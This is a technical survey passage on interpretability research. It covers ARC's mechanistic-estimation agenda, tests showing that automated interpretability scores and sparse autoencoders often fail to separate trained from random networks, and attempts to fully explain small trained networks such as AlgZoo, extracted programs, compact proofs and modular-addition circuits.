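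Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights themselves into a structured part, which training selected to reduce the error, and a random part. For example, training might add uᵢvⱼ to the entry in row i and column j of a 256 by 256 table of random weights. The table has 65,536 entries, but 512 numbers are enough to describe the added pattern. Given those numbers, an estimator could handle the pattern separately and treat the rest as ordinary random weights.

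More generally, the idea of sophistication is to treat unusual weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution. ARC hopes that methods for typical draws can then handle trained networks too. One proposal is to look for a shorter program that quickly reconstructs the network and then runs it. If an estimator works without advice on every program that cannot be shortened this way, the shortened program could serve as the explanation for the original. ARC does not know whether E could find such a program in the time available.

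ARC has tried the approach on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation can fail on such trained weights, so ARC instead approximates the network with a polynomial and uses the polynomial's coefficients as advice. The average output is an infinite sum of terms built from those coefficients. In 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it had no efficient method for moderate widths.

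### Objections and ARC's replies

The principle depends heavily on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. Without that word, ordinary sampling would trivially satisfy the principle. ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. The conjecture about reversible circuits does not use the word, but a verifier could satisfy it using advice that nobody would recognise as an explanation.

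David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can decide what an explanation should cover. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he observes that some regularities have no deeper explanation within the network, such as "Obama" often following "Barack" in text, which is due to a fact about the world. But if researchers may take such facts for granted, they might also take for granted that a model always behaves well when tested, which is what a safety researcher would want explained.

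In a 2026 reply, ARC says an explanation may take facts about the data as given, preferably simple ones, but must account for everything the network computes from them. The claim that a model always behaves well is not a simple fact about the data, because stating it precisely takes about as much information as describing the model. By contrast, an explanation of a chess network should make it possible to deduce how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a comparable number of games. ARC hopes that one explanation about as large as the network will be enough for typical questions of this kind, with some extra advice for very specific ones. It concedes that this makes the plan more ambitious.

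Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can understand them, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could find such explanations. The no-coincidence principle could still hold, because a scrambled program may have a short explanation that describes the original program and how it was scrambled. But someone who has only the finished weights might have no feasible way to find that explanation.

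ARC replies that E follows the training and could record structure before later steps hide it. This would help only if the structure is recognisable when it first appears, and nobody has shown that it is. ARC also lacks a non-trivial example that it fully understands. One of its researchers wrote in June 2026 that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

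## Interpretability scores on networks with random weights

ARC has no full explanation of any large network, so nobody can yet use its standard to count how many are interpretable. Most interpretability researchers use less demanding tools, which search for recognisable patterns in a network's internal activity and score them automatically. With a reliable score, researchers could sample many settings of the weights, score each network and report the share that pass. A reliable score should be low for a network that has learned nothing, so networks with random weights are a natural way to test it.

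Adebayo and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced an image classifier. If the map looks much the same after someone replaces the trained weights with random ones, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites another network's activity using a large dictionary. Each dictionary item has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across one layer. If x is the list of numbers in that layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

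x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is an item's direction, each f is a number that measures how active the item is, and b is a constant. An encoder computes the activities from x, using a layer of weights and a ReLU, and a decoder adds up the directions. The dictionary usually has many times more items than the layer has units, but only a few items should be active at once. Both choices follow from the superposition hypothesis described earlier.

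To train the autoencoder, researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record the layer's activity at every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Gradient descent then adjusts the autoencoder, but not the original network, to reduce

squared error of the approximation + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

where λ controls how strongly training penalises activity. For example, suppose a layer has two units with outputs 3 and 4. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce this exactly with activities of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The single direction (0.6, 0.8) also reproduces it exactly, with an activity of 5, so the penalty favours using one item. Some newer versions have no penalty and simply keep the k most active items.

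The method became popular after *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a transformer with a single layer of 512 hidden units. One dictionary item was active on DNA sequences, which no single unit specialised in. A team member rated dictionary items and units for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 for the items and 0 for the units, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

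### How a language model scores an explanation

Nobody can read through tens of thousands of dictionary items by hand, so researchers give a language model passages in which an item is active and ask it to write a short explanation. A language model then receives the explanation and some new passages, and has to predict where the item is active. The better the predictions, the higher the score. In the one-layer study, Anthropic's Claude predicted an item's activity on 540 tokens, and Bricken and colleagues measured how well the predicted ranking matched the true one. (Researchers also score single units in vision models.)

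Another method, fuzzing, takes less compute. The language model is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the item. In detection, a related method, the model only predicts whether a passage contains any activating token. Results from both methods can be summarised by the probability that the model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

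None of these tests checks whether the item affects the network's output, or whether it exists because of training.

### Trained and random Pythia models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on several versions of each model, with dictionaries 64 times the layer's width and 32 items active per token. For each autoencoder, they scored 100 random items, using a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights to write and test the explanations.

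Three of the versions had random weights. One was Pythia before training. In another, each table of weights was replaced with normally distributed noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained table. The third was the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input) and the corresponding table at the output. The control was the trained model with new random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token occurred, so its input contained no information about the text.

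| Version of Pythia 6.9B | Fuzzing score | Spread of an item's activity over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Above chance | Grows in later layers |
| Three versions with random weights | Similar to trained | Usually narrow, and does not grow in later layers |
| Trained, with noise as input | Near chance | Wide in all layers |

The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. On measures of how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the layer's activity, the trained and random versions were also much closer to each other than either was to the control. The pattern persisted with ten times as much training data for the autoencoder and with different dictionary sizes.

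A side experiment by Heap and colleagues suggests that the explanation score is insensitive to the dictionary's quality. They shrank the dictionary for the one-billion-weight model to twice the layer's width and allowed only four active items. The reconstructions became clearly worse, but the explanation scores hardly changed.

### Single words and broader concepts

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the trained and random versions. For each dictionary item, they took the passages that activated it most and worked out the share pₜ of its total activity that fell on each token t. They then calculated the entropy,

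H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

An item active only on the token "small" has an entropy of zero, while one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of three bits.

In the random networks, most items had low entropy at every depth. One item in the untrained Pythia responded to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaching, medical simulators or sports shoes. An item in another random version responded to the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Both items responded to spelling regardless of meaning. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. For instance, one item responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

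Entropy alone does not show whether a network is random or interpretable. The control had the highest entropy because its items responded to noise. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token items, which have low entropy, in their trained network when the dictionary was small, apparently because one item had to stand in for many uses of the same token. The clearest sign of training was that only the trained model had items that were active on many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted their activity well.

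### Why random networks might score well

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, because any particular word or concept is rare, and that random networks preserve it. Suppose a token's embedding is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros and D is a table of directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but an autoencoder could still find the same sparse list z. Activation functions complicate this argument, so Heap and colleagues also tested it on artificial data.

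They built inputs from 512 directions in a space of 256 dimensions, with about five directions active at a time, and passed them through a small random network. For comparison, they used Gaussian noise with no sparse structure. As expected, an autoencoder could represent the structured inputs with much sparser activity than the noise. After the random network processed both, the difference was much smaller, and even the processed noise had a fairly sparse representation. This supports their other hypothesis, that random networks strengthen or even create sparse structure.

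They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. In the noise control, the input had no consistent relation to the text and explanation scores were near chance, so sparse activity is probably not enough for a high score. An item also has to be active on the same tokens each time, which can happen in a random network if it preserves information about which token it received. The bias of random weights toward simple functions makes this more plausible, since a simple function is less likely to destroy that information.

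### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They used three restricted autoencoders as baselines on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. The second had a fixed random encoder. The third started with random decoder directions that could turn by at most 37 degrees, keeping their cosine similarity to the starting directions at 0.8 or above.

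They compared these baselines with ordinary autoencoders on several tasks. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the layer's activity that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing tests how well the single best item predicts a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing task, researchers transfer the activity of certain items from one word to another. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder in the middle of Gemma, with an average of 160 active items.

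| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions can turn by up to 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explanations of the fully trained autoencoder's items predicted their activity with 90% accuracy, compared with 88% when the directions could turn at most 37 degrees. Even with a fixed random encoder, about 30% of items had explanations that were more than 70% accurate.

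Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, which is too strong. Across both models, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. The 37-degree limit also leaves more room for learning than it may seem to. If d is an item's random starting direction and v is a useful direction at right angles to it, training can turn the item to 0.8d + 0.6v, which has a cosine of 0.6 with v. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fixed directions, which are a cleaner test, did much worse than full training at reconstruction and editing, but almost as well at probing. With 73,728 items to choose from, some will predict a given concept by luck.

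An experiment on artificial data gives clearer evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well without recovering the directions that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues generated activity from 3,200 known directions, some of which were active far more often than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly recovered the directions that were active most often, so one that reconstructs activity well could still miss a rare feature.

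### Where scores separated trained from random networks

Bricken and colleagues had already tried random weights in 2023. They shuffled the entries within each table of weights in their one-layer transformer, which kept the numbers but destroyed their arrangement. The resulting dictionary had many items for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or mathematical text, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. According to Heap and colleagues, automatic explanation scores also differed between the trained and random networks in that study. They consider this consistent with their own results, where the gap was widest in the smallest model.

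*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports another contrary result, from transformers trained to continue written records of chess and Othello games. The records list only the moves, so a model has to infer where the pieces are. Researchers know the true position after every move, so they can check the dictionary against it without needing explanations from a language model.

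For chess, the checklist had 768 facts, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece. The coverage score takes the dictionary item that best detects each fact, such as a knight on f3, and averages these items' detection scores. An item's detection score combines how often the fact is true when the item is active with how often the item is active when the fact is true. A second score measures how well the items can reconstruct the whole board. Items that are right about some fact at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games are used to predict positions in 1,000 other games. Heap and colleagues report that autoencoders extracted considerably more of this structure from trained networks than from random ones.

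Heap and colleagues suggest that the data may explain the difference, because useful concepts in board games are not necessarily rare, as most words are. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that in a small Othello model, the number of active items sometimes approached the layer's full width of 128. Language models more typically have 10 to 20 active items for a layer of width 512. The choice of score probably also matters. An item that only recognises the move "Nf3" would get a good explanation score but be a poor detector of a knight on f3, because the knight may stay there for many moves or leave on the next one.

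### Aligning a random network with an algorithm

Scores for dictionary items describe parts of a network. Another approach starts with a whole algorithm and tests whether the network carries it out. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of this approach called causal abstraction.

The main language task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. To test whether the network uses this variable, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activity into a new list of numbers. They assume that some of these numbers hold the variable and replace them with the corresponding numbers from another sentence.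 They then convert the list back into layer activity and run the rest of the network. If the network carries out the algorithm, its answer should change exactly when the algorithm's answer does.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, any network passes this test for any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The inputs must be countable, no two of them may produce the same activity in any layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also have enough parts to match the order of the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task. Because each input produces distinct activity, a sufficiently complex map can identify the inputs involved in a swap and select activity that leads to the required answer. A network can therefore pass the test because of computation done by the map.

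The theorem applies to networks that solve the task, but the experiments also tested random networks, which do not. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched random Pythia models almost perfectly. For a small random multilayer perceptron on a different task, the match was above 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a linear map, the match for the Pythia model with 410 million weights became nearly perfect only after full training, and it roughly followed the model's accuracy.

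Limiting the map to linear functions therefore helps distinguish trained networks from random ones. But this limit would also reject a trained network that stores the variable non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Another check is to test the map on new examples. When the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, the match was poor, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names.

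### Many explanations for one network

Many incompatible explanations of even a small trained network can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched for every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. XOR can be built from simpler steps in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, and another is to check whether either x is true without y or y is true without x.

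They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations of its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activity. They also tested two algorithms for XOR by swapping intermediate values, as in the tests above. Both algorithms matched parts of the network with a perfect score, in 159 different ways in total.

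Some of these circuits may differ only in units that hardly matter, so the totals may exaggerate the disagreement. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five units. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but no network in these experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues do not think preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because a slightly larger circuit may still be the right one.

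An explanation of a network may not have to be unique. If someone only wants to predict or control the network, any account that lets them do so may be good enough. But if several accounts pass a test while contradicting each other about what happens inside the network, passing is weak evidence that any one of them is true. Counting a network as interpretable whenever some explanation passes would make interpretable networks look far more common than they are.

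### Faulty scores or readable random networks

Random networks score high partly because the scores are faulty and partly because the networks do contain readable structure. An explanation such as "active on the word 'small'" can correctly describe part of a random network, and anyone can confirm it by looking at examples. In this sense, the network has parts with meanings, but the meaning comes from the text and the network only preserves it. The score is misleading when researchers treat it as a measure of how well they understand what the network computes.

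Separate evidence suggests the scores are too lenient. They barely changed when Heap and colleagues used a much poorer dictionary, and they stayed high when Korznikov and colleagues restricted the autoencoder's directions. Neither result shows that autoencoders find nothing useful in trained networks, and neither group claims that it does.

Tests that depend on what the network computes are harder to pass by copying the input. One such test is locating a chess piece from a list of moves. Another compares what activates a feature with how the feature affects the output. The DNA feature in the one-layer transformer was active on DNA sequences and also made the model more likely to predict further DNA letters. Bricken and colleagues point out that the autoencoder never sees these effects during training, so the agreement must come from the transformer. There would be no reason to expect this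 agreement in a random network.

No one has used any of these scores to estimate how common interpretable networks are. Heap and colleagues compared one trained model of each size with a few random versions, which is enough to test a score but too few to survey the design space. If they had classed every network that scored as well as the trained 6.9-billion-weight Pythia as interpretable, they would have included its random versions, which cannot predict text.

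## Attempts to explain small trained networks completely

Researchers can test whether small trained networks are interpretable more directly than with automatic scores, by trying to explain each network completely and recording whether they succeed. The success rate depends heavily on what they accept as an explanation and how they choose the networks.

### AlgZoo

ARC applies the strictest standard, under which the total surprise may not exceed the amount of selection that produced the network. *AlgZoo* contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained on one of four simple tasks. The largest network that ARC "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 weights. ARC failed to fully understand the next largest one it studied closely, which has 432 weights.

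ARC has spent most of its time on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a network has d hidden units, which all start at zero. After reading each number x, it updates the list h of their values:

new h = ReLU(Ah + ux).

After the last number, the network computes Ch, which gives a score for each of the n positions, and answers with the highest-scoring position. The table A has d² weights, u has d and C has nd.

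### Ten weights and two numbers

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand that never makes a mistake, and its design is easier to follow. After the first number, its units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), and the difference between these is x₀. After the second number, they hold

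ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, and the score for the second position is the second unit minus the first. For the numbers 3 and 5, the units go from (3, 0) to (2, 0), so the scores are 2 and −2 and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but the sizes of its weights are less tidy. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six wedges of the input plane the input falls in. In four of the wedges, only one unit is active at the end, and the answer is right even though a₀ and a₁ differ. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, and both units are active there. In these wedges the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

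This is enough to calculate the error rate. The line where the network switches its answer misses the line x₀ = x₁ by an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. The two inputs come from identical bell curves, so every direction in the plane is equally likely. The share of inputs between the two lines is therefore

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

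| What the explanation checks | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each entry of A is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The estimate leaves almost nothing unexplained, so the total is about 40 bits. (The second row arguably counts some facts twice, because the sizes of the entries of A already determine which coefficient is larger.) ARC considers this total a plausible match for the amount of selection, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal to get such a low error rate, so it counts the network as fully understood.

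The method amounts to checking every wedge, and the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps. A network that reads three numbers and has four hidden units, 32 weights and 98.5% accuracy is already too complicated for ARC to accept such an explanation. For that network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid repeating similar checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that it amounts to a full understanding.

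### What is missing at 432 weights

The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that some of its units have clear roles. For example, the values of units 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if all the numbers have been negative. At each step, unit 2 becomes the sum of the two units' previous values, and unit 4 becomes ReLU(x − that sum), where x is the new number. If the numbers are 2, 5 and 3, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 2), then (2, 3), then (5, 0).

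Other units build on this pair. Unit 6 holds the largest of all the numbers except the second most recent, minus the latest number. Unit 1 does the same but leaves out the third most recent instead. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

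But this does not explain the trained network. Only five of its 16 units have such simple connections, and most of the other 11 draw on many units at once. ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-made network. It also ignored small weights in its descriptions, and the resulting errors become more serious for units that depend on several others. It therefore has no adequate way to deduce the figure of 95.3% from the weights. ARC has posed a public challenge to do this as efficiently as sampling, which it would consider a major breakthrough even without a full understanding of the network.

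### Partial solutions from readers

Several readers of ARC's post attempted the challenge. One fitted a formula to the activity of four units, using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest arrived. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that activity, but the reader had not examined ten of the other units and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

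Another reader, Martin Keane, set all the inputs except the two largest to zero and found that the network then got every answer right. This suggests that the other eight numbers interfere and cause its mistakes. Disabling almost any unit greatly reduced its accuracy. In Keane's account, the hidden units' activity moves along a spiral as the network reads further numbers, and the output weights turn the angle it has reached into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

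Someone replied asking Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step. Given these, every step is linear, so many steps combine into a single table of weights. But each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy needs its own table, which makes 90 tables for a list of ten. Keane did not report an accuracy estimate in the discussion.

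The abstract of Hilton's August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still describes models of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". As of early December, no person or AI system appears to have published a full explanation of the 432-weight network.

### Programs extracted from recurrent networks

Success is more common if an explanation only has to be a working program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for recurrent networks, using 62 tasks on lists of whole numbers or binary digits. Their method has four steps:

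1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task with 100% accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights with changes that leave its behaviour the same, such as replacing the hidden units with combinations of them.
3. Group the hidden activity into clusters, and label each cluster with binary digits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that link the labels from one step to the next, and write them out as a Python program.

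In the network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden activity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carried digit. The program adds the numbers column by column, which is the usual method.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. It found one for adding up numbers modulo 3 (keeping only the remainder after division by 3), but not for the same task modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. In some failures, noise put a few wrong entries in the table of labels. In others, such as the failure to find the most common digit, the network stored information as continuous quantities that don't form clusters. Michaud and colleagues say many of the failures were narrow.

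A correct program can still be hard to read. The program for adding the last five numbers contained lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190" until the second step reduced it to storing the last five numbers and adding them. Michaud and colleagues found that networks usually store whole numbers in skewed, shifted combinations of their units, presumably because there are many more messy ways to store them than tidy ones. This is the same volume argument against readable weights, although here a change of coordinates often undid the skewing and shifting.

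In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) changed the transformer architecture to make programs easier to extract. Every intermediate number has its own slot, attention can only copy a number from one position, and each small calculating unit normally takes two inputs. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with discrete values, and the approach also worked on several tasks with continuous quantities. After the researchers removed the calculating units, the network for finding the larger of two numbers used attention instead of arithmetic to pick the larger one. These results show that many networks can be readable when their design is restricted, but ordinary transformers don't have these restrictions.

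### Programs extracted from ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small, standard transformers. RASP is a family of simple programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions, another combines the information at those positions, and a third transforms the result at each position.

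One method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program. The program is an exact translation if one component, layer normalisation, behaves linearly, but it can be enormous. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every part that makes little difference to the answers, which reduced that program to three lines that count the characters and output the one with the highest count. A program for sorting numbers was also easy to follow. At each step, it looks for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written.

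Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the networks on inputs shorter than 50 items and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

| Type of task | Network also works on longer inputs | Network fails on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |
| Formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule) | 9 of 14 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |

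In this sample, networks that had learned a general method were much easier to explain than networks of similar size that had not. The test accounts for part of this difference. It required the program to match the network on long inputs too, where the networks in the right-hand column make errors that a short program is unlikely to reproduce. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on short inputs, they could extract programs from some of these networks but not others.

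The 90% threshold is also far more lenient than ARC's standard. A program could disagree with the network on one input in twelve and still count as a success, even if those are the inputs where the network makes its mistakes.

### Proofs about 151 transformers

Using an explanation to prove how well a model performs is a stricter test, because an explanation that overlooks something important gives a weak guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer and a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

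They studied one of these networks in detail. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one less, and copies the number that gets the most attention. They then measured the relevant weights in all 151 networks and found the same mechanism in each.

To test how useful this explanation was, Gross and colleagues used it to prove lower limits on each network's accuracy, with 102 proof strategies. The simplest strategy runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that if the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on lists that mix them. The shortest proofs rely on details of the mechanism, such as attention depending almost entirely on the size of the number receiving it. The table compares three of the strategies.

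| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use details of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column gives the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation is right. Proofs that used more understanding of the network were generally shorter, but their guarantees were weaker. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

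Small errors are the main obstacle to proving a useful guarantee. The table of weights that controls attention is dominated by one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, but the table is a product of several smaller ones. If a proof simplifies each of these separately and assumes that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, the guarantee becomes worthless. The errors in the real network mostly don't combine like that, but Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why. They suggest that estimating what typically happens, as ARC does, might work better than proofs.

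### Two ways to add on a circle

The 151 networks share one mechanism, but networks trained on the same task can learn different ones. Researchers have studied this most closely with modular addition, where the network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p.

Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), found that a one-layer transformer trained with p = 113 places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Each number a has the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/p. The network then combines the two angles with the identity

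cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. It gives each possible answer c a score of about cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It does this for several values of w and adds up the scores, which makes the right answer stand out more clearly from the others.

Later that year, Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar transformers can use a different method. Instead of adding the angles, these networks take the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Since

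(cos u + cos v)/2 = cos((u − v)/2) cos((u + v)/2),

and the same holds for sines, the midpoint lies on the line at the average angle, which is enough to work out the sum. But if the two points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The network then has to rely on its other values of w. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the settings or the starting weights could switch a network from one method to the other, and that some networks used both in parallel.

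### A dispute over groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that networks trained to combine such operations represent each one as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. They believed that all their networks used versions of this method, but which matrices a network used, and the order in which it learned them, varied between training runs.

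Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), studied the same problem and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place. If one rearrangement moves the first object to second place, and the next moves the object in second place to third, the combination moves the first object to third place. Enough such facts identify the combined rearrangement. Both teams had evidence that their explanation matched the network's weights and behaviour.

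Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2025). They found structure that both had missed, then tested their own explanation by turning it into a proof, as Gross and colleagues had done. For rearrangements of five objects, the proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee, even though they had convinced their discoverers.

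In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues argue that the different methods for modular addition are also versions of a single method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a whole number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Similarly, each cluster of units narrows down the answer, and together the clusters determine it. If the modulus p is prime, as 113 is, there are no exact cosets, so the units respond to approximate ones.

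Whether two training runs produce "the same algorithm" thus depends on how abstract the description is. A description that fits every network may be too general to predict any one network's errors. ARC acknowledges the work on modular addition and groups but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the networks in *AlgZoo*.

### How researchers chose the networks

| Study | Networks explained | Standard | Networks chosen |
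|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2 of the 3 described in detail | Surprise no greater than the amount of selection | One task at three sizes |
| Michaud and colleagues | 32 of 62 | A program with 100% accuracy | The smallest successful network found for each task |
| Huang and colleagues | 17 of 28 | A program that agrees on at least 90% of inputs | The network for each task that did best on longer inputs |
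| Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross | 45% | A proof of at least 95% accuracy | Many training runs on one group |

None of these figures estimates what share of trained networks in general can be explained. The 45% is the closest, because it is based on repeated training runs on the same task. Gross and colleagues' finding that all 151 of their networks shared a mechanism also comes from such runs. But each result covers only one task and one simple kind of network.

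The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of networks. Michaud and colleagues wrote their list by hand, favoured functions that they expected ReLU networks to learn easily, and dropped every task on which training did not reach 100% accuracy. Of their 32 successes, 14 require the network only to repeat a number or add numbers up. Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from this list but left out those whose rules standard symbolic operators cannot express. Michaud and colleagues' method succeeded on 52% of the tasks in the original list, but Zhang and colleagues credit it with 21 of their 24 discrete tasks, or 88%.

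Nearly all of these tasks also have a short algorithm that people already know, so researchers can look for it in the weights and recognise it when they find it. Nobody can write down a comparable algorithm for recognising faces or continuing a conversation, so a network that does these things may contain nothing familiar. However, the selection of networks does not always make the results look better, since ARC published its networks because they are hard to explain.

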